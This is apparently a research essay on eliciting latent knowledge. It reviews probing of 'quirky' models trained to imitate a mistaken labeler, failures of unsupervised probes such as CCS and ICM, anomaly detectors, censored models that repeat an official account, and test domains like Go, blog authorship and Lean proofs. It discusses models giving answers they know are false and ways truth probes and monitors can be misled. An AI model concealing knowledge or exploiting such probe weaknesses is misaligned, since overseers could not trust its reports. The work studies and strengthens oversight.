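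Mallen and colleagues measured success as performance gap recovered, using AUROCs instead of accuracies. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method showed the model each question with each of the two possible answers and trained a probe on both sets of activations. This probe recovered 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's at the same difficulty, and 75% when also trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In the harder test its AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

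The models' activations encoded the truth almost as clearly when they gave Bob's answers as when they gave Alice's. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's. The models therefore seem to have computed both the right answer and Bob's. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes trained on Bob's labels did not simply follow the model's output in Alice's prompts. These results are encouraging, but they also suggest a risk. If Bob's answers remain readable whatever the model says, a developer who trained a probe on Bob's labels could end up with one that reliably predicts Bob's answers instead of the truth.

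The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose a layer without looking at scores on Bob's questions, because those scores would have revealed information about the answers the test was meant to withhold. They used the earliest layer at which the probe came within 5% of its best advantage over chance on the kind of data it was trained on.

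The recovered share of the gap averaged 75% but varied widely across datasets. The same method recovered 92% on reviews, 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. For capitals, the models had barely learned Bob's rule, so the floor (0.89) was close to the ceiling (0.93) and the recovered share was mostly noise. For authors, the floor and ceiling were both 0.64, and for modular addition the ceiling was only 0.60. Ceilings this low suggest that the models did not know many of the hard answers, so these datasets had little knowledge gap to begin with.

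More capable base models gave better results, which is encouraging for oversight, but more varied prompts made results worse. When Mallen and colleagues replaced the single wording of each question with ten or more different ones, the average share recovered from Mistral 7B across all their probing methods fell from 63% to 41%. Asking every question in a shared format that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" reversed most of the drop. A probe that works on one wording may therefore rely on that wording more than its score suggests.

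### Flagging Bob's answers

An overseer who can't extract the right answer might still want to know when not to trust the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues tested this by collecting the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and fitting a multidimensional bell curve to them. They then measured how far each hard question's outputs lay from the curve's center, adjusting for how much the outputs normally vary. Although the detector had seen no examples of Bob, this distance separated his hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average, and almost perfectly on most of the datasets where the models had learned to treat the two characters differently.

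But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by noticing when it was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for the labeler who answers truthfully and another 16 for the one who follows the false rule. Detectors were fitted on prompts with four of the truthful names, then tested on the other 12 truthful names and 12 of the false-rule names. The extra names made detection harder on many of the datasets and easier only on modular addition.

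With the new names, a detector much like the original one averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors still worked well on arithmetic, but on the other subjects their average scores for Llama were close to chance. Llama had never properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on some of these subjects, which would leave nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for reviews and city populations, and detectors still failed there.

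Johnston and colleagues also scored the detector separately on questions where the false rule happened to give the right answer and questions where it didn't. On Mistral, its AUROC was 0.83 where the two characters agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. It picked out Bob-like prompts at least as well when Bob was right, so it was detecting a different way of answering rather than false answers. An overseer could use the detector to decide which cases to investigate, but not to tell which answers were wrong.

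### Three advantages a real overseer lacks

Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained their models on the true answers. They had objected that earlier models trained to predict measurements might never have learned the outcomes behind them, and their own design removes that doubt. But it also required someone to supply correct answers to the hard questions, which were used to train the model but not the probe. Training the model to give the right answer as Alice may have made that answer easier to read from the activations than a fact the model had only picked up from text.

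The name in the prompt is another advantage. It determines which of two answers the model should give, so fine-tuning rewards keeping both available. In an ordinary dataset, nothing marks which labels are mistaken. A model trained on it learns to give only one answer to each question, and if that is the labelers' answer, nothing in the fine-tuning rewards computing the true one. Mallen and colleagues recommend testing models trained without any obvious sign of which labels are reliable.

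In four of the datasets, Bob's name marks the error and also makes the question about his opinion, such as whether he thinks a city is the capital of its region. A model that answers yes for New York City correctly reports what Bob thinks. For these datasets, the experiments show that a probe can find the truth while the model answers a question about someone else's belief. That is useful to know, but it is not quite the same as finding the truth behind a false statement.

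The most serious difference between this test and the vault is in the probe's training data. The probe is trained on prompts where the model is being truthful, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer would not normally know which prompts those are. They expect overseers to use questions that the overseers can check, assuming the model answers those truthfully. But a model that always simulated its labelers would also get those questions right, because the labelers do. A probe trained on them might learn to read the simulation, and would then fail wherever the labelers fail.

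An experimenter could test this case with the existing quirky models by training a probe only on Bob's prompts, with questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, and then applying it to questions where the rule gives the wrong one. Every training label would be correct, but the probe could fit the labels by reading either Bob's answer or the true one, while the model followed Bob throughout.

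### Features that compete with truth

Labels from easy questions might teach a probe the wrong thing, so some researchers have tried to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) shows a model each question twice, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". It looks for a probe whose probabilities of truth for the two versions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, add to one and are not both close to one half. The rationale is that a model's knowledge should be consistent in this way and few other things inside it would be. A simpler method drops the consistency requirement and picks the direction in which the differences between the two versions vary most.

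When Mallen and colleagues trained these two kinds of probe on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. When they trained the probes on all the questions, including those no overseer could answer, the share fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the simpler method. This is a poor result because a method that needs no labels should be able to improve with the extra questions. These shares correspond to AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.65, not far above the floor of 0.53, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

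A proof by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, shows how such a failure is possible. For each question, CCS tries to minimize

$$\big[p_+-(1-p_-)\big]^2+\min(p_+,p_-)^2$$

Let $h$ be any yes/no feature of the question, equal to 1 or 0, and consider a probe with $p_+=h$ and $p_-=1-h$. The first term is then zero because the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero because one of them is zero. This probe gets a perfect score, whatever the feature is. Bob's false rule is a yes/no feature of the question, so a probe that outputs Bob's answer satisfies CCS as well as one that outputs the true answer. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and which one training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

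Farquhar and colleagues then added conspicuous features to prompts that asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Probes trained without labels dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word 100% of the time. When the prompt stated whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

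Another of their tests is closer to a systematically wrong labeler, because the prompt never stated the labeler's answer to the question being asked. The model had to pick the topic of a text. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, answered correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so an overseer who trained just one would have had a nearly even chance of getting one that simulated Alice. The simpler methods remained accurate here, so competing features do not always mislead a method.

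One reply is to add stricter tests of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove distractions such as "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people, which would pass any test that a model's own beliefs pass. Defenders of the approach answer that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Their own results don't settle the matter because, as they point out, the probes in the film-review test may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not Alice's opinion.

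Canavan and colleagues extended these tests in February 2026 to more methods and more realistic data. In their math problems, adding a professor's agreement with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When one solution had extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when one was in the past or future tense, most stayed within two. These results suggest that a person's opinion is much more salient in a model than style is, which is a problem because the labelers' opinion is what a reporter most needs to ignore.

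Their other datasets already contained competing features. On the political statements, only some combinations of many probes avoided following political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual content. The researchers had hoped that combining many probes would help, since at least one of them might track the right feature. Combinations did better on the political statements but not on the comments.

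Training on correct labels for an easier task did not fix the problem either. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on simple number comparisons, and it too tracked political leaning more than accuracy. The methods were also poor at recognizing questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions as about the math. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a summary of the same experiments, reports that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

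Methods without labels therefore depend on truth being the most prominent feature in the data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows the same weakness in a test where a model judged which of two poems was better, and the hidden standard favored poems that mention the sun. The paper's method searches for labels that are consistent with each other and easy for the model to predict. It failed because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem. Such methods could find it just as hard to identify a truth for which people have no concept.

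Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that go unnoticed. In their experiments, they used an answer key to discover that a probe had learned political leaning. An overseer without a key would see only confident, consistent answers. The results apply to prompts and probes. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and a fine-tuned reporter might do better or worse.

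### Models trained to repeat the official account

Researchers invented Bob and the professor for their experiments. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for a case in which ordinary training had produced false answers. They used models that Chinese companies had released for general use. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse to answer, leave out important facts or make false statements. As with Bob's rule, the errors are systematic, and the official account supplies a specific wrong answer.

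The researchers had a language model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics. They collected five answers to each of the 960 questions from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They gave refusals a middling score, so the selection favored questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it refused to answer. They used ten of the questions to tune their methods and kept 90 for the test.

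To make the answer key, they asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, each question 20 times and split its answers into individual facts. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and a model from another company confirmed it. This gave more than 1,500 reference facts, about 17 per question. For a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

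Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and another model judged whether each answer mentioned, contradicted or omitted a reference fact. In the table, a fact counts as mentioned if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. The last column gives the share of facts mentioned with the most successful elicitation method.

| Model | Mentioned | Contradicted | Never mentioned | Mentioned with best method |
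|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 27.9% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 28.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | – |

The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the first column doesn't estimate how often these models are truthful in general. Comparing it with the last column is more informative. The successful methods changed the form of the prompt, placed examples of truthful answers to unrelated questions before it, or fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty in general, but none eliminated false answers.

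Some of these methods may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness also helped, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the effects of censorship training may weaken in long conversations and that further training may partly undo them. Like the methods that work on models with a secret, these methods may therefore fail on a human simulator, which has no censorship to disrupt.

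### Inferring knowledge from occasional correct answers

With quirky models, the experimenter could check what the model knew by changing Bob to Alice. Researchers outside the companies that made censored models can't do this, because they have no record of what the developers trained the models to say and no way to turn the censorship off. Casademunt and colleagues instead infer what the models know from the times they answer correctly. For example, Qwen3-32B usually gave the official account of how government policy had affected Uyghur traditions, but it occasionally described the restrictions, which it could hardly have done without having learned about them.

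Elicitation strengthens this argument. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model went from mentioning 26.5% of the facts to mentioning 73.2%. The fine-tuning data and the examples in the prompts contained nothing about the censored topics, so the extra facts must have come from what the model had already learned or could work out.

The models' judgments of their own answers support the same conclusion. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It separated truthful from untruthful answers with 86% accuracy, counting both kinds equally. The smaller model scored 83% and GPT-4.1 mini scored 92%. A probe trained on unrelated statements, which the model had read after being told to be accurate or inaccurate, reached 71% on the larger model and 83% on the smaller one. These figures exclude answers on which the researchers'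 measures of honesty conflicted, so accuracy would probably be lower across all answers.

However, recognizing a false answer takes less knowledge than supplying the true one. A model could mark an answer as inaccurate because it reads like an official statement, without knowing what really happened. Asking directly for a confession was also much less reliable. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased, it reported a problem with 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones.

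Other researchers have begun using this kind of question to test lie detectors. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, a language model judge labels each answer about a censored topic as truthful, deceptive or a refusal, and the researchers discard the refusals. The judge sees only the question and the final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so it can establish that an answer is false or misleading, but the researchers have to infer from other evidence whether the model that wrote it knew better.

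### Human beliefs and individual facts

No one has tested whether Bob is a good substitute for a mistaken person. People don't follow one rule without exception. Someone who usually assumes that a state's largest city is its capital may still know that Albany is the capital of New York. Models are also trained on a huge amount of text by people with real misconceptions, whereas the quirky models learned Bob's habits from brief fine-tuning. The knowledge they use to imitate Bob may therefore differ greatly from what they would use to imitate a labeler.

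Some evidence suggests that models represent real human beliefs separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes false statements people in a past era believed from false statements they would have rejected. Its direction was nearly unrelated to that of a probe for truth. If models also represent the beliefs of present-day labelers separately from truth, a probe could in principle detect truth without being influenced by those beliefs.

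But the paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. This matters more for human errors than for Bob's. A probe that measured only likelihood would reject "25 + 31 = 66", which is unlikely to appear in text, and so would seem to have found the truth. The same probe might accept a common misconception, because it appears in text often.

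Experimenters could test this by replacing the rule with mistakes that people make. They could ask a few hundred people to name capitals, record the most common answer for each region and fine-tune a model to give those answers in Bob's prompts. They could fine-tune another copy to follow a written rule that is wrong equally often. If probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered much less of the gap with the human errors than with the rule, results from written rules would be too optimistic. The comparison would still cover only errors that somebody has already corrected.

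Censored models give realistic false answers, but it is uncertain which facts they know. There is strong evidence that a model knows many of the reference facts, but much weaker evidence that it knows any particular one. A fact counts as known if the model mentions it in at least one of ten answers and never contradicts it. Some of these mentions could be guesses. For example, a model asked about commemorating the dead could easily guess candles. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a fact in each answer would have a 40% chance of mentioning it at least once in ten independent answers.

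The models may also believe some of the official account, since their training text probably included official statements. When the 8-billion-parameter model contradicted a fact even after the most successful training, it may have been concealing what it knew or repeating what it had learned. Casademunt and colleagues note that its low scores could mean it is more heavily censored than the larger model or less capable.

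One control would be to add invented facts that sound as plausible as the real ones and count how often the models mention them. If the invented facts almost never appeared, a mention of a real fact would be good evidence that the model knew it. The control would not help with real facts that a model never mentions, because the model might never have learned them or might still be withholding them.

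## Narrow domains in which models already outperform people

Models are already better at some tasks than the people who would label their answers. Computers play chess and Go better than any human, and language models now prove theorems that most mathematicians could not. In these domains, experimenters don't have to create a knowledge gap by inventing a fact, writing a false rule or giving labelers only three minutes, and the labelers make the mistakes that people really make. This avoids the problems that it is often unclear whether a censored model knows the fact it denies, and that a quirky model errs only because researchers trained it to. The experimenter still needs an answer key from a source other than the labelers.

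### Cotra's case and the trouble with AlphaGo Zero

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, she argued more broadly that developers should practice supervising "narrowly superhuman" models, which outperform some group of people at some task, while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Her reason was that developers may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything.

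Cotra thought some of these models were more useful than others. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so developers can reward winning directly, and enough training on that reward brings out everything the network can do. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, where no simple program can score an answer and training has to rely on human judgment. She looked for tasks where a model did badly mainly because it wasn't using its abilities to help, rather than because it lacked them.

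Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who read a draft, thought it might be better to ask people directly to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra worried that this would lead to work on errors that people can easily spot, rather than on the interesting cases, where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point. The same concern applies to honesty tests, since a test made up of obvious falsehoods involves no knowledge gap between the model and its labelers.

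### Whether the model has knowledge to report

One reader of Cotra's essay questioned whether GPT-3 had medical knowledge that anyone could elicit. The model might have a fairly accurate picture of disease but distort it to imitate a particular forum user. Or it might have absorbed many claims about disease without distinguishing the true ones from the false. In that case, developers could get good advice only by supplying a filter for truth, and the knowledge would really come from the filter. The reader guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere in between.

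Another reader replied with the example of a hypothetical drug whose side effects depend on 15 facts about the patient in a fairly simple way. A model that had read enough posts by patients might learn this relationship even if medical science had not worked it out. It would then know far more than doctors about this one question, even if it seemed unremarkable in conversation. The first reader agreed that this was possible but doubted its relevance, because being able to recover the relationship from the statistics of a model's imitations doesn't show that the model has a belief about side effects that it is failing to report.

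Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also commented on the draft, assumed that GPT-3 had a large store of medical knowledge. He complained that nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the network apply it. He had more hope for research that located the knowledge than for attempts to draw it out by applying rewards from outside. He saw sandwiching as a different problem, in which people use a capable system to search for good answers and try to avoid finding ones that merely fool them. He suggested that researchers could study that problem by training with people who are easy to fool and checking the results with people who are harder to fool.

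### Why approval can't be the answer key

One commenter also argued that a project that judges its results entirely by human feedback will select for answers that look good. Such a project may also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because investors and engineers are swayed by the same answers. The commenter exempted sandwiching from this objection, as long as training used nothing from the experts, and Cotra endorsed that condition.

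Even so, the commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution to sandwiching without a major conceptual advance. People have faced similar problems for centuries. A business owner who knows no law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants, will usually write a worse contract than an owner who is an expert in contract law. Another commenter replied that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well, and that AI might provide the equivalent of that year. Cotra thought too few people had worked on the problem to know how hard it was.

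Because of the objection, a test of honesty can't use approval as its answer key. It also can't use subjects like abortion. Labelers and experts may disagree about abortion without either group being mistaken, so the experts' view can't serve as a record of the truth. A suitable domain needs a record that doesn't depend on what anyone finds convincing.

### Go players that explain themselves

Go provides such a record. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano suggested training one model both to play Go and to answer questions in English, then fine-tuning it to answer questions about board positions. Cotra's objection to AlphaGo Zero is weaker here, because winning rewards good moves but not true statements about them. The table lists questions like the ones he proposed, with a plausible source for each answer key.

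| Question | Possible answer key |
|---|---|
| Is this group of stones alive or dead? | Exhaustive search in small positions, a strong program's play in larger ones |
| Which stone breaks this ladder (a zigzag chain of forced moves)? | Playing out the forced moves |
| What will the opponent do? | The opponent's next move |
| Which of these shapes is stronger? | A strong program's results when it plays on from each |

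Suppose the labelers are Go beginners who can follow a ladder but tend to assume any large group is safe. The experimenter trains the model on their correct answers about ladders, then asks it about large groups that are dead. A human simulator would call these groups alive. The model's moves help to show what it knows, since a strong player seldom defends a group it knows is dead. If the model abandons a group during play but calls it alive when asked, it probably isn't doing so out of ignorance.

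But the model might also fail because it never learned to connect English with the board. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a reader worried that a model with separate systems for Go and English might be unable to talk about individual stones. Christiano's first guess was to have a network turn the board into a 19-by-19 grid of vectors, one per point, which a language model could consult along with the preceding text. The reader pointed out that a person given a Go problem in words can picture the stones and then study the picture, whereas a network might have to do both in one pass. Christiano agreed that a test using only language would be easier to start with.

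The advantage of Go is that the experimenter can control what the model has read. Christiano thought that GPT-3's pretraining might well be enough to favor true answers, but he was considerably more skeptical about other domains. To use this control over what the model reads, the experimenter would have to remove books and websites about Go from the English text. Otherwise the model could answer as a Go teacher would, and the test would have the same weakness as the French test.

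Researchers have also tried to transfer knowledge from a game-playing network to people without using words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that affected its choice of moves but were unusual in human games. Four top grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

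This suggests that experts can learn from a network even when nobody has put its knowledge into words. But the answer key was AlphaZero's own choice of move, so the test measured how well the players had learned to agree with AlphaZero. No reporter answered questions about the positions, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on the grandmasters' earlier opinions would repeat them or report what AlphaZero had found.

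### Guessing who wrote a blog post

For a language model, the closest thing to a ready-made gap may be the task of telling a man's writing from a woman's. Wen, who also led the study of time-limited evaluators, tested models on this task with different colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The model was given a blog post by a man and one by a woman and had to choose which was more likely to be the man's. The posts came from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection in which the bloggers had stated their own gender, and those statements served as the answer key.

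Models did much better than the five annotators the researchers hired, who were native English speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. The annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Source of answers | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 60% |
| Llama model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% |
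| Llama model trained on labels it generated itself | 79.7% |
| Llama model trained on true labels | 80.5% |

Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability, and neither did using commercial chat models directly.

The gap between 60% and 80% is large, but people and models might well struggle with the same pairs, since some men and women write in ways that neither people nor models would expect. If an honest model got 80 of 100 pairs right, including 57 of the 60 that people get right, it would be right on only 23 of the 40 that people miss, little better than guessing. The experimenter would therefore need the true-label model's score on those 40 pairs for comparison.

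Here too, the model may have seen some of the blogs in pretraining, along with the bloggers' profiles, because the blogs had been public for years. The researchers could not inspect Llama's training text. They argue that such contamination is unlikely to explain their results on other tasks, partly because the untrained model was often close to chance, but this argument is weaker for the blog posts. To avoid this problem, an experimenter could collect posts written after the model's training data ends.

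### Internal Coherence Maximization

The self-generated labels came from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that make sense together. Let $D$ be a set of questions $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. ICM scores the set by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\sum_{i,j}c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j)$$

The first sum measures how well the pretrained model $\theta$ can predict each label after seeing all the others. The second counts contradictions, with $c=1$ when two labels can't both be right and $c=0$ otherwise. For the blogs, two labels contradict each other if one says post A is more likely than post B to be by a man and the other says B is more likely than A. The weight $\alpha$, usually 50 at the start, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

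There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Choose a few questions, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to resolve it and keep the one that scores highest.
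4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, accept the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Because the search can revise earlier labels, a bad start has a limited effect. In one test, making all the initial labels wrong lowered accuracy only moderately. Giving every question the same label would make the labels perfectly predictable, and the contradiction count prevents this trivial solution. When the researchers removed the count on a task that compared chatbot answers, the search almost always ended with every question getting the same label.

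CCS looks for a consistent feature in a model's activations, but any yes/no feature can meet that requirement. ICM also requires the labels to follow a pattern the model can easily predict. On a test of common misconceptions, ICM scored 90.9%, while CCS scored 63.0% even with the better of its two directions and the best layer.

But a labeler's mistaken belief can also be easy to predict. Suppose a model can infer each label with 90% confidence when the labels follow its own best guesses about 100 pairs of bloggers, and with 99% confidence when they follow a stereotype, such as that men write about computers. Neither set contains contradictions. The sums of log probabilities are

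$$100\ln 0.90\approx-10.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\ln 0.99\approx-1.0$$

so ICM would prefer the stereotype. The 79.7% accuracy shows that nothing so harmful happened with the real blogs, where the model's most natural reading of the question apparently matched the truth about as well as true labels could teach it to.

ICM did no better than guessing on poems that the researchers had secretly ranked by whether they mentioned the sun. This failure is weak evidence about honesty, because the model had no information about the arbitrary preference and so could not have reported it. A harder test would use something that a model demonstrably tracks when it makes predictions but that people have no word for. ICM starts from a question in human language, so it is unclear what the experimenter would ask.

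### Whether near-chance labelers believe anything

ICM uses no human labels, so its success with the blogs does not show what a model would learn from labelers who know less than it does. An experimenter could test this by training the model on many annotators' answers and checking whether it repeats their mistakes. But labelers who are right only 54% of the time may not have a belief for the model to simulate.

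We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the annotators guessed at random or shared an uninformative stereotype. Five annotators judging 48 pairs make 240 judgments, and 53.8% of those is 129. Random guessing would get at least that many right about one time in seven. Annotators who all relied on the same stereotype could score about the same while agreeing on every pair. A human simulator could learn nothing from random guesses, but it could easily learn a shared stereotype. That stereotype would be wrong on nearly half the pairs, so it would be an excellent source of disagreements.

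Agreement between annotators would distinguish these cases. If each annotator independently has a 46% chance of being wrong, at least four of the five will choose the wrong post on about 14% of pairs, or roughly seven of the 48. If all five use the same stereotype, they will all choose the wrong post on about 22 pairs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes the human labels as perfectly consistent, but for this task that means only that the labels don't contradict one another when the posts are swapped. The paper reports the annotators' accuracy but not how often they agreed.

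Even if the labelers' answers are random, the model might still simulate human answers if it already expects people to hold certain beliefs. It may know from pretraining which post most people would guess a man wrote, and it could give that answer even though these annotators did not. Experimenters could measure this by asking the model what most people would guess, then checking how often its answers to the original question match those guesses.

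### Mathematics with a proof checker

Mathematics has a stricter way to check answers. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a statement and its proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms. By contrast, the true labels for school mathematics problems in the ICM experiments relied partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the steps of each solution.

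By late 2026, models were proving results that most people, including most mathematicians, could not have labeled. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Also on October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) reports that the proof has a formal version in Lean, and that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

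A result that nobody had proved before also addresses the worry about pretraining well, because the model can't have learned the proof from someone who already knew it. This advantage lasts only until the proof is published, since later models may train on the paper. An experimenter should use unpublished results, or at least results that appeared after the model's training data ends.

Suppose a model has found Lean proofs of 200 unpublished results. The experimenter turns each into a yes/no question, half about the result and half about its negation, so that always answering "yes" scores 50%. Mathematicians from neighboring fields answer without seeing the proofs. They may expect a pattern to continue because it holds in every small case they know, and a model could predict that error. If they get 60 questions wrong, those form the disagreement set. The experimenter then trains the model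 on the mathematicians' answers to easier questions, all of which they answered correctly, and tests it on the 60.

Training on proofs could also spoil the test. If developers rewarded the model for proofs that Lean accepted, it has already practiced giving correct mathematical answers under a reward that labelers' mistakes couldn't affect. Its honest answers might come from that practice rather than from training on the labelers' easy questions. The experimenter can reduce this problem by using Lean to reward only formal proofs and testing the model on plain-language answers, as in Christiano's version of Go. Some of the effect would probably remain, because writing formal proofs and answering in plain language are closely related skills.

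### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean can check only what someone has formalized. It would catch a sign error in a step written in Lean, but when a model writes a proof only in ordinary mathematical prose, the answer key still depends on careful readers.

The formal statement must also mean the same thing as the question. For natural numbers, Lean defines $0-1$ as $0$, so the statement "$n-1$ is less than $n$ for every natural number $n$" is false in Lean because it fails when $n$ is zero. A person reading it in the ordinary way would call it true, and an honest model that answered "true" to the English question would be marked wrong. This mismatch is easy to find, but one in the definitions of a research paper may not be. Labelers who can't follow the mathematics may also be unable to check the translation, so the experimenter needs experts to check it even when checking the proof doesn't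 require them.

A proof checker also can't settle claims that nobody has proved or disproved, because the lack of a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. If a model thinks an open conjecture is probably true but tells people it is probably false, Lean can't reveal the discrepancy. A test built from completed proofs therefore covers the questions on which a model had the strongest grounds for its answer, and leaves out its hunches.

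Nor can a checker tell how the model arrived at a proof. For example, the sum of the first $n$ odd numbers is $n^2$. A formal proof can go one step at a time, using

$$n^2+(2n+1)=(n+1)^2$$

To explain why the first n odd numbers sum to n², a teacher might prefer a picture in which each odd number adds an L-shaped border of dots to a square. Asked how it found the proof, a model could describe this picture because people like that explanation, even if it had only tried standard techniques until one worked. Lean would accept the proof in either case. The proof file shows which earlier results the proof uses, so the experimenter can check a claim that it does not rely on a certain lemma, but not a claim that the picture led the model to the proof.

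Experimenters could test indirectly whether the model relied on the picture. If it did, disrupting the part of its activations that represents the picture should make similar proofs harder to find. But that requires knowing how the model represents the picture, which is itself a problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Experimenters could instead give the model new problems on which the picture helps and the step-by-step method doesn't. Success would show that the model can use the picture, though not that it did so the first time.

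### Questions with no outside record

In each of these domains, the correct answer is on record somewhere outside both the model and the labelers. The bloggers stated their gender, a game of Go ends with a winner, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. The overseers of the vault have no such record of whether the diamond is safe. If they had one that they trusted, they could consult it instead of the reporter.

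If a method had worked in several domains and with labelers at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to fail when models went from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning needed careful qualification. The method might have worked only because the system could not yet model human psychology in detail, because it was not searching very hard for answers that people would accept, or because the world looked the same in training and testing. He wanted researchers to list such conditions instead of assuming that the method would still work if the conditions changed.

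The existence of a record is another such condition. A model may be able to tell which questions someone could check, since a formal theorem or a finished game looks quite different from a question about an overseer's blind spot. A reporter that answered the first kind truthfully and the second kind as its labelers would could pass every test in Go, blog posts and mathematics. Experimenters can make the difference harder to recognize by using records the model has no reason to expect, such as a sealed document or a measurement that nobody will read until after the test. Even these questions have a record, though, because an experiment cannot score answers without one.
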